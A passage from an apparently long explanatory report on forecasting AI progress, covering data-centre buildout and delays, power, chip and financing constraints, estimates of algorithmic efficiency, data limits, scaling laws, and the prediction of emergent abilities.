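Knuhtsen and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, think the 50% figure is badly misleading. They argue that most of the "delayed" capacity was never going to open in 2026, and that two companies alone have more than 5 GW under construction in the United States. Over six months, their forecast for the big cloud companies' North American sites at the end of 2026 changed by only about 1%. SemiAnalysis sells that forecast, so it has a reason to advertise its accuracy. But its test for a serious project is sensible and easy to apply. The developer should have at least two, and preferably all three, of land, permits and a source of power, and should have ordered the equipment that takes longest to arrive.

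Even serious projects fall behind schedule. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast when five sites, all well under way, would reach 1 GW of total power. Epoch AI has since published the power capacity of the sites' computers alone, and cooling and other equipment add 20% to 50% to that figure.

| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW | Computer power in late November 2026 | Reached 1 GW? |
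|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January 2026 | 1,037 MW | Yes |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February 2026 | 946 MW | Yes |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | March 2026, borderline | 636 MW | No |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | Below 473 MW | No |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | 824 MW | Probably |

Judging by the chips installed at each date, New Carlisle reached the threshold in March, about two months late, and Colossus 2 was still well below it in April. In June, Epoch AI estimated that Prometheus had 760,000 H100 equivalents. That would still place it among the five largest sites, but it is no longer listed among them. Epoch AI must have either lowered its estimate or changed which buildings it counts as one site.

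This record is consistent with SemiAnalysis's steady total, because a site that opens in May instead of February is three months late but doesn't change the total for the end of the year. A small discount on sites under construction is therefore enough when forecasting a yearly total. A forecast that depends on one particular site should allow for a delay of at least several months, and occasionally years. For example, Oracle told investors that its New Mexico campus would be ready for customers in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis now expects 2029 because the site depends on a gas pipeline that regulators haven't approved.

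### A projection for 2028

To estimate total capacity, a forecaster can sort projects by stage and estimate the share of each stage that will arrive on time. Sightline's figures show 5 GW under construction and 11 GW only announced. If, for example, 90% of the first amount and 10% of the second arrive on time, the total is 5.6 GW, about a third of the 16 GW headline figure. Doubling the amount under construction would nearly double this estimate, whereas another 10 GW of announcements would add only 1 GW, so it makes sense to focus mostly on counting what is being built.

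Epoch AI uses construction progress to estimate when data centers will open. It says a building usually starts operating about 150 days after its roof is finished, as long as the cooling and power equipment is in place. The number and size of the cooling units show roughly how much power the computers will draw. Epoch AI's *Methodology* combines this power figure with the owner's usual type of chip to estimate computing capacity. The database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute (interval 30% to 79%), and its projections extend only two or three years ahead.

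Epoch AI expects its estimates for the largest sites to be within a factor of 1.3 on capacity and within three months on date about 80% of the time. Its own publications have differed on capacity by about the same factor. In November, one put Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100 equivalents and another put it at 1.1 million.

In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that no site would be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. A site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would reach 3.5 million H100 equivalents in November 2027, and Meta's Hyperion would reach 3.7 million in January 2028, compared with about 5.3 million on the fitted trend. Epoch AI describes this as a return to trend, and 3.7 million is within the trend's error band, but the computing capacity of the largest site would grow only about 2.2-fold a year from mid-2026 to the start of 2028.

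Suppose that Cedar Rapids and Hyperion each have a 60% chance of being ready by spring 2028. If the causes of delay are independent, there is an 84% chance that at least one site will be ready. If the only risk is a shortage of electrical transformers that would delay both, the chance is still 60%. Including more sites makes a projection more reliable only if they don't all depend on the same suppliers.

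If Hyperion opened on time and spent 100 days on one training run at a third of its peak speed, it would perform about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, 40 times Grok 4's training compute. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would reach about 6 × 10^28 FLOP by mid-2028, so the largest site would supply only a third of that. A developer could make up the difference with a longer run or by linking several campuses, but linking is still uncommon and companies have so far demonstrated it only for smaller runs.

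### Power, chips and money

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chip production as the tightest limits. It projected that a single data center campus could draw 1 to 5 GW by then.

Power has kept up with the study's range so far. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, New Carlisle passed the lower end in 2026, and the record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months. If that pace continued, some site would pass 5 GW in 2028. But Colossus 2, used for 100 days at a third of its peak speed, would perform only about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of the study's figure for a training run. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, a run of the study's size would arrive in spring 2029. At fourfold growth, it would arrive in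 late 2029.

Data center builders have worked around grid constraints by paying for new power plants, installing gas turbines or fuel cells on site, and buying land that already has a connection. Local opposition is harder to overcome. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* put the value of projects delayed or stopped by local opposition in the first quarter of 2026 at $130 billion. Wilden's *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (2026) reported that, after the November elections, the analytics firm Orennia estimated that another 191 GW of planned capacity was at risk. Planned capacity on that scale must be mostly early-stage projects, so the main effect will probably come after 2028.

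Chip production may be a tighter limit than power. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. High-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that sits beside an AI processor, rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

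A gigawatt of computers costs about $38 billion up front, including the building. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies planned to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, some of it for leases and power contracts that will only provide capacity later. As of June, the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep increasing investment.

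Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a construction programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Investors lend to a separate company that buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic, and the lease payments repay the debt. The chipmaker Broadcom guarantees most of the debt. Investors charged 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part and 8.5% on $4.5 billion that has no guarantee and is repaid after the rest. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for Anthropic, but the arrangement depends on larger companies taking on much of the risk, and they can't guarantee unlimited amounts.

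Smaller builders were already in financial trouble by October. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI data centres, fell 23.6% in a week, and some bonds traded at distressed prices, according to 정's (2026) summary of Financial Times reporting, *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*.

### Whether growth must slow by 2030

The best argument that the leading AI companies' compute growth will slow is that they can't keep increasing their share of the world's total. Anthropic and OpenAI together had about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold, so the leading companies were growing partly by taking a larger share. If two companies start with 20% and keep growing at those rates, they will have 40% after about two and a half years and 80% after five. Their share can't grow much more after that,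 so their growth must fall to the world's rate unless the world's rate rises.

Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth in compute would require investment to more than double every year, even with better chips. Total AI investment was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. If it is still $1 trillion in 2027 and then doubles each year, it will reach $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of what the world produces today.

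The companies' plans already suggest some slowing. OpenAI internally forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 GW in 2025. If that means 12 GW, its power capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold before. Building it will require $300 billion to $400 billion of investment.

People who expect growth to continue can point to revenue. By May 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion, up from about $9 billion when the year began. If AI earns similar amounts across the economy, $8 trillion of investment could pay for itself, and lenders would have reason to provide it. Broadcom and its financial partners already plan to fund more than 20 GW for AI companies through 2028. Compute spending showed no sign of slowing in November either, when Epoch AI found it growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

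But this argument assumes much of what a forecaster is trying to predict. AI would have to speed up economic growth before 2030 to pay for the compute that is supposed to make that speedup possible. This could happen, since revenue has grown much faster than most people expected, but forecasters shouldn't assume it by default. The leading companies' compute growth seems more likely than not to slow by about 2029.

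Even if investment levelled off completely, better chips would eventually keep total compute growing at about 1.5-fold a year. If compute growth slowed, time horizons would probably grow more slowly too. A hundredfold increase in compute takes less than three years at fivefold annual growth, a little over four years at threefold, and more than eleven at 1.5-fold. Slowing from fivefold to threefold growth would delay a capability that needs ten times today's compute by about eight months, and one that needs ten thousand times as much by nearly three years. A fall to 1.5-fold growth would delay the second by well over a decade.

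## Projecting data and algorithmic efficiency

If spending on compute slows, better methods and data could still keep effective compute growing quickly, but they are harder to project than chips. Outsiders can count data centers in satellite photographs, but they can't see how a company trains its models, so researchers have to infer efficiency from the finished models. Efficiency was also the input that Cotra's 2020 forecast got most wrong.

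### Adding time to a scaling law

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected test results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a standard scaling law:

$$L = L_0 + \frac{a}{N^{p}} + \frac{b}{D^{q}}$$

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the amount of training text, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). *L*₀ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The other letters are constants the researchers estimate from the data.

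They then assumed that each year of progress has the same effect as multiplying *N* and *D* by fixed factors. Suppose a year's improvements make a model perform as if it had 1.5 times as many parameters and 1.8 times as much data. Training takes roughly 6*ND* operations, so the improvements are equivalent to using 1.5 × 1.8, or 2.7, times as much compute.

In their preferred fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore rose about 2.7-fold a year, but the data are consistent with 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The range is wide partly because developers improved their methods and increased their compute budgets at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each lowered the loss.

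The fit also assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any given date, which they clearly aren't. The coding company Magic matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the compute, according to Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). If efficiency triples each year, that gap equals about three and a half years of progress. Dropping the assumption of equal efficiency could make the estimated growth rate much higher or up to nine times lower, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

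### Comparing models with the same score

A simpler method is to pick a test score and measure how much less compute newer models need to reach it. With only a few models, the estimate can be far off. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, efficiency would rise 5^12-fold, or about 244 million times.

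Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoided relying on single pairs by combining 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models. (The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method.) They then assumed that

$$\text{capability} = k \ln(\text{training compute}) + b$$

The slope *k* is how much a model gains from extra compute when the recipe stays the same, and *b* is the quality of the recipe. The estimate of *k* is 0.168, an average over three generations of Meta's Llama models, which were used because each generation comes in several sizes with the same recipe. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

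This result depends heavily on *k*. The Llama 2 models alone give a fourfold gain a year, the Llama 3.1 models give a twentyfold gain, and the full range is from 1 to 50. The less extra compute seems to have helped, the more of the improvement must be attributed to better recipes.

Time horizons provide another estimate of efficiency growth. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models that, with a fixed training recipe, ten times the compute lengthens the time horizon about 2.8-fold. Time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, effective compute must have grown about 14-fold a year. Training compute grew nearly fourfold a year, which leaves about 3.5-fold for efficiency, with a confidence interval from about 2 to 37.

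| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | What the models had to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× | Loss on standard texts |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3.5× | 2–37× | Time horizon |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 1–50× | Score across many benchmarks |
| Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's review | 10× | 2–50× (80% interval) | Capability, counting all training |

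These ranges overlap so much that the estimates don't really contradict each other. They also measure different things, since the 2024 estimate covers only pretraining and the others include at least some of the gains from later training, which can be large. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models (interval 35% to 75%).

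A forecaster who wants to project pretraining loss should therefore use a rate of about threefold a year. For benchmark scores or time horizons, 3.5-fold to sixfold is more appropriate. Using the sixfold rate to project loss and then adding a separate allowance for reinforcement learning would count some of the same gains twice.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Multiplying compute growth by efficiency growth assumes that an improvement helps small and large models equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with and without the main improvements since 2012. Most single changes saved less than half the compute. If the gains were independent, multiplying them would give a 21.7-fold saving, but a model with all the changes needed only 7.9 times less compute, so the improvements overlapped.

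The biggest improvement was the Transformer, which began replacing an older network design, the LSTM, in 2017. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loose loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a tighter one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023 gives the Transformer a 352-fold advantage.

Another gain that depends on scale came from the Chinchilla rule, a 2022 finding that developers should increase parameters and data in equal proportion. Earlier practice had put too much of the extra compute into parameters. Correcting this raised efficiency another 3.7-fold by 2023, and everything else in the reconstruction raised it 2.6-fold. The total gain since 2012 is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. In logarithmic terms, the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of it. Someone still training at 10^16 FLOP might have gained only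 20-fold over the whole period.

This also means that the measured rate depends on the baseline. A developer could train a larger Transformer every year without changing the recipe. Its models would become 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs of the same budget, but no more efficient relative to slightly simpler Transformers.

The evidence is seriously limited because the largest models in the experiments had about 29 million parameters. The 352-fold figure comes from extrapolating the LSTM curve by roughly five orders of magnitude, so a small error in the curve's slope would change the figure a lot.

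Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the problem is small in practice, because AI companies probably compare each new recipe with one from a few months earlier, at nearly the same scale. In his hypothetical example, a new design might save 10% of compute at 10^20 FLOP and make training four times as efficient at 10^25. Comparing it with a ten-year-old baseline would count the whole rise between those scales as progress in methods, but comparing it with last quarter's recipe would include very little of that rise.

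That is a good defence of the companies' internal figures, but outsiders don't have them. The public estimates cover many years in which budgets grew enormously, so they probably include some gains from scale. If compute growth slows, forecasters should expect measured efficiency growth to slow somewhat too.

### How much comes from better data

Researchers' measures of algorithmic efficiency include gains from better training data. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data explained most of the gain, though he thought new network designs and training methods were starting to contribute more. Developers had moved from raw web pages to filtered and partly machine-written text aimed at the tasks they cared about.

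In September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published an experiment that separated the effects of better data from those of better algorithms. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public dataset. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The datasets ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered. Patel and Han then trained models using old recipes on new data and new recipes on old data.

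At each of five training budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP, they looked for the best balance between model size and amount of data, using the same tokenizer throughout. They scored the models on OLMES, a group of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, because comparing loss would have been unfair when each model had learned from different text.

At 10^19 FLOP, moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute. Moving from the 2019 model recipe to the 2025 recipe had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. These gains average 1.51-fold per year for data and 1.24-fold per year for models.

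The measured gain from changing both was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, compared with the 44-fold gain suggested by multiplying 12.0 by 3.7. Gundlach and colleagues found the same kind of overlap, which is a good reason not to project efficiency by multiplying separate improvements.

Grok 4's training run used about 50 million times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest. They give several reasons why their result may not hold at that size:

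- Small models can store little, so it matters a lot what they read. Large models can learn from a huge, messy collection and still pick out what is useful. Strict filtering could even hurt them, because it leaves so little text that they must read it many times.
- Much of the work on models has gone into making large training runs possible at all, by keeping them stable and fitting them into memory. This doesn't count as a saving in a small run that would have worked anyway.
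- Some improvements help only large models, or only models that read long documents.
- The tests consist mostly of ordinary English. The Pile, a dataset with many scientific papers, patents and computer programs, did worse than OpenWebText, but a coding test might well have reversed that.

They also did only limited tuning of each recipe and left out synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The experiment is good evidence that data mattered more than recipes for small models, but it doesn't provide much evidence about the split at the largest companies. Its total of 1.57-fold a year isn't a good estimate for those companies either, because the most important gains since 2024 came from training that the experiment didn't cover.

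### How much data is left

Better filtering can't keep improving the data from the same web pages forever. Under the Chinchilla rule, the amount of data needed also grows with the square root of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, a developer who follows the rule needs about 2.2 times as much data each year. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030, would use 400 times as much compute as Grok 4 and so need 20 times as much data.

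In the same 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text and would grow by about half by 2030. After allowing for quality, repetition and other kinds of data, it expected there to be enough data for a training run of between 6 × 10^28 and 2 × 10^32 FLOP. At the low end, data would run short before power. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also lists data among the things that could slow AI progress before 2030.

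Developers can train on the same text more than once. *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining* (Satheesh, Mandal et al., 2026) cites earlier work showing that the first few passes over web text are almost as good as new text and that later passes add little. Newer methods get more out of repetition, for example by penalising large parameter values much more strongly than usual to reduce memorisation. Satheesh and colleagues used such methods to match models trained on up to 56 times as much unique data for molecules, and up to 24 times as much for DNA and crystals. If large language models could gain even a fraction of that, developers could mostly make up for a shortage of text by using more compute.

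Models can also generate training data. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and needed about 3% of the compute. But the 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, so distillation can make efficiency seem to rise faster than it does for the best models, which have no larger model to learn from.

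Reinforcement learning offers a way around that limit. The model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and the successful attempts become new data. Genewein and colleagues think this self-generated data could get developers past a shortage of text fairly smoothly. The method works best in mathematics and programming, where results are easy to check automatically, but for most jobs no one has a program that can check the quality of the work.

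Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which would take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data would slow a rapid acceleration but not stop it. The slowdown is the important part for forecasting a particular capability, since a few years of collecting examples could easily determine when it arrives.

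Much less is known about video and robotics. Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that images, audio and video might triple the data available for training, which would cover less than two years of growth at 2.2-fold a year. Robots have no equivalent of the web, because people rarely record the forces and movements of their work. Somebody has to collect that data with real machines or generate it in a simulator. Satheesh and colleagues describe a similar problem in chemistry, where decades of laboratory work have produced between 1,500 and 450,000 labelled molecules for each task in a leading benchmark. Forecasters therefore need separate evidence before applying efficiency trends from text to robots.

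### Why efficiency needs growing effort

Efficiency rises because people look for improvements, and each one they find leaves fewer easy ones. Economists describe this with a research equation, which Whitfill and colleagues apply to AI:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

*A* is algorithmic efficiency and *E* is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 0.5, for example, quadrupling the effort doubles the pace. The exponent β measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

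Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. As *A* rises, the growth rate falls unless *E* rises too. For efficiency to grow at a constant rate, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast, so

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_E$$

where *g* is the growth rate of each quantity. A straight line on a logarithmic chart of efficiency is therefore what we would expect to see if research effort had been growing exponentially. It doesn't mean that efficiency would keep rising by itself.

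Suppose β is 1 and efficiency is tripling every year when the company freezes its research effort. Efficiency then rises by the same amount each year, and after five years it has grown 6.5-fold. If effort had kept growing fast enough to sustain the old rate, efficiency would have grown 243-fold.

What counts as effort is disputed. Whitfill and colleagues mostly use the compute that a company spends on experiments, assuming that a lack of chips holds research back more than a lack of people. They also give a version that counts both compute and researchers. With estimates for OpenAI, researchers have a weight of about 0.67 and compute 0.33, and λ/β is near 0.95. If research compute grows fourfold a year and staff 1.6-fold, effort grows about 2.2-fold and efficiency about 2.1-fold. If compute growth falls to twofold, efficiency growth falls to about 1.7-fold.

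The 2.1-fold result is lower than most of the measured rates. The weights may be wrong, or some of the measured gains may have come from larger training runs rather than research, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest. The calculation also counts only human researchers, although AI systems now do some of this work.

The equation describes smooth average progress, but individual discoveries vary widely in size. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time. In October 2026, Herman Brunborg cut the record from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds with a single idea, giving the model hints from short word sequences it had looked up. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reports that this was a bigger improvement than all the others since 2025 combined. The idea might not help large models at all, since many tricks stop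 working as models grow, but it shows that a sixfold gain can follow a long series of 1% gains.

Pretraining progress at the largest scale may also have sped up in 2026. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of the company's own code in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The loss figures combine the effects of compute, methods and data, so they can't show how much of the change came from efficiency. But the estimates in the table above all come from models released by 2025, so they could be too low for 2026.

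### From efficiency to effective compute

Each year effective compute grows by the growth in training compute times the growth in efficiency, so the time it takes to grow by a factor of *M* is

$$t = \frac{\log M}{\log(\text{compute growth} \times \text{efficiency growth})}$$

For a millionfold increase, the results are:

| Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute growth, if compute grows 5× | Years to a millionfold increase | Years if compute grows only 3× |
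|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10× | 6.0 | 7.7 |
| 3× | 15× | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| 6× | 30× | 4.1 | 4.8 |

Disagreement about efficiency growth affects the forecast less than the gap between the estimates suggests. A sixfold rate is three times a twofold rate, but with compute growing fivefold it shortens the wait by only a third, because compute supplies much of the growth in either case. Even Anson Ho's guess of a tenfold rate gives a wait of 3.5 years. For a thousandfold increase, all these waits are half as long, and the difference between the waits at twofold and sixfold efficiency growth shrinks to about one year.

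Published forecasts of effective compute can also differ because they start from different kinds of compute. Genewein and colleagues multiply annual growth factors of 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for investment and 3 for efficiency, then round the result from 11.25 down to 10. The first two factors give compute growth of 3.75-fold a year, below the fivefold rate for the largest language models.

The last column of the table is too optimistic if efficiency depends on compute, as both the research equation and the results on scale suggest. Suppose compute growth falls from fivefold to threefold a year, and this reduces efficiency growth from threefold to twofold a year. A millionfold increase would then take 7.7 years instead of 5.1. A forecaster who accounted only for the slower compute growth would expect it after 6.3 years and miss more than half of the delay.

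## From lower training loss to new abilities

A forecaster who can project effective compute can predict a future model's pretraining loss fairly well, but predicting what that model will be able to do is much harder.

### What a scaling law predicts

The loss depends on how much probability a model gives to the text that comes next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The developer shows the model "I really like" and looks up the probability the model gave to "chocolate". The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities over the test text. If a model gave every correct token a probability of 37%, its loss would be 0.99, and at 47% it would be 0.76.

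Researchers usually write the scaling law from the previous section with these letters, where *N* is again the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*E* is the loss that no amount of scale can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the loss added by limited model size and limited data, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly those terms shrink as model size and data increase.

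The DeepMind team behind the Chinchilla rule estimated in 2022 that *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Their own model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives

$$L = 1.690 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936$$

Making both the model and the dataset ten times larger takes about 100 times the compute and halves the sum of the two penalties, from 0.247 to 0.124. Another hundredfold increase in compute would roughly halve it again.

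These constants apply to one training recipe and one kind of text, and even then they are uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated them in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) from data they read off the original paper's charts, and got 1.82 for *E*. The uncertainty has little effect on predictions for the next model but a large effect on predictions of how much the loss can still fall after a millionfold increase in compute.

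The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows how well the method can work. OpenAI fitted a curve to the losses of small models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used it to predict GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's own code. It made the prediction soon after training began, and the final loss was very close. From models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve short programming problems, grouped by difficulty. Those predictions were mostly good, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

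Other abilities did not follow the trend. In a task called hindsight neglect, the model has to judge from the odds whether a bet was sensible, ignoring how it turned out. Larger models had been getting worse at this, yet GPT-4 answered almost every question correctly. Two years later, OpenAI's staff said they could predict the loss but still called the way lower loss brings intelligence "mysterious", as quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on how the company trained that model.

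### Whether abilities appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than guessing while models above a certain size did well. The tasks included multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. If abilities arrive this way, a forecaster can't predict them from the scores of smaller models.

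Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method had produced the jumps. Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits and the test gives credit only when all five are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will get 3% of the sums right. At 80% per digit it will get 33%, and at 95% it will get 77%. Steady improvement on each digit can therefore look like a sudden jump in the test score. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the sudden abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared on tests scored by exact match or multiple choice.

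A smoother measure is useful to a forecaster only if they also know what level of it counts as success. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a simple case in which an underlying score *z* rises with the logarithm of a model's scale *s*, and the model passes when *z* exceeds a threshold τ. Using logarithms to base ten, the scale at which the ability arrives is

$$z = a \log_{10} s + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad s^{*} = 10^{(\tau - b)/a}$$

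The compute needed to reach a threshold score grows exponentially with that score, so a modest error in the threshold causes a large error in the compute estimate. If ten times the compute adds five points and the forecaster sets the threshold wrong by five points, the compute estimate will be wrong by a factor of ten. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, that error moves the forecast date by about ten months.

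The choice of metric doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, reports that researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied one case in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They compared ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of small, openly available models. The runs at each size differed only in their random starting point.

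One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten models learned it. At smaller sizes, some never did, and the others learned it at unpredictable times. A model's probability for the correct next token stayed close to zero, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. The jump happened when the model learned attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens it uses. When the researchers put the later copy's attention patterns into the earlier one, they recovered most of the ability.

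Near the size at which a skill like this first appears, a forecaster can give only a probability that the next model will have it. Well above that size, chance should matter less, since the larger Pythia models learned sooner and more reliably. But the Pythia models are thousands of times smaller than the leading ones, and companies are unlikely to train a leading model ten times to test whether the same pattern holds.

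A model can gain particular skills suddenly while its loss falls smoothly. Jason Wei (2024), in *Intuitions on language models*, points out that a model learning to predict the next word is learning a huge number of tasks at once. The loss averages over all of them, so it still falls smoothly if each skill arrives abruptly but at a different time. A smooth loss curve is therefore no evidence that any particular skill will arrive gradually.

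### Which scores a forecaster can predict from small models

Even when small models do better than guessing, a task score depends on more than the loss measures. The loss counts only the probability of the correct text, but to answer a multiple-choice question correctly, a model must also give the wrong options lower probabilities than the right one. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right option from 20% to 30%, and that of a wrong option from 15% to 35%. The larger model has a lower loss on the question but gets it wrong, while the smaller model got it right.

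Scores also follow different curves on different tasks. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that some rise steadily with scale, some level off and some fall. The paper describes a neural network that learns from the histories of openly available models and predicts how a new model's scores will continue. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curve. However, the network requires a model's earlier scores, so it is better at continuing a trend than at predicting the start of one.

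It is easier to predict which of two training datasets will produce the better model than to predict that model's score. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment with 25 datasets. On several well-known tests, models using 0.01% of the final compute correctly predicted the better dataset over 80% of the time. To get this result, the researchers had to measure the probability that models gave to the right answer instead of counting passes and failures. This method helps developers choose data, but it doesn't tell forecasters what the final score will be.

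Forecasts of the score itself have improved a lot for one kind of test. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, deal with small models that score almost zero by giving them part of the answer. In the simplest version, the researchers put the beginning of a worked solution in the prompt. They found that accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, and that more help has much the same effect as a larger model. In simplified form,

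$$\text{accuracy} = \sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where *C* is the logarithm of compute and *H* is the amount of help. (The full version adds a floor and a ceiling.) The small models provide plenty of scores at high values of *H*, which is enough to estimate all three constants. The forecaster then enters the compute of the large model and sets *H* to zero.

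The researchers tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a series of models trained on the same recipe. Without help, every model below 10^22 FLOP scored 2% or less, while the largest, at 10^23 FLOP, scored 25.9%. The method predicted the largest model's score to within three points using only models with up to 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth as much compute. For this forecast, they gave help differently, by letting a stronger model that could see the solution influence each token. An ordinary curve fitted to the unaided scores gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models up to 10^22 FLOP barely improved it.

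The ordinary method can do far worse than that. With two small Qwen2.5 models and a competition mathematics test, it predicted a score near 100% for a model that got 12%, while hinting was off by three points.

These results came under favourable conditions. The GSM8K models shared one recipe, and the researchers trained several copies of most sizes. With only one copy of each, the average error was 10.2 points instead of 3.3, which fits the finding that chance affects what small models learn. Hinting also requires worked solutions, so it could help predict when AI will pass an exam that people can already pass, but it can't be used directly on a problem nobody has solved.

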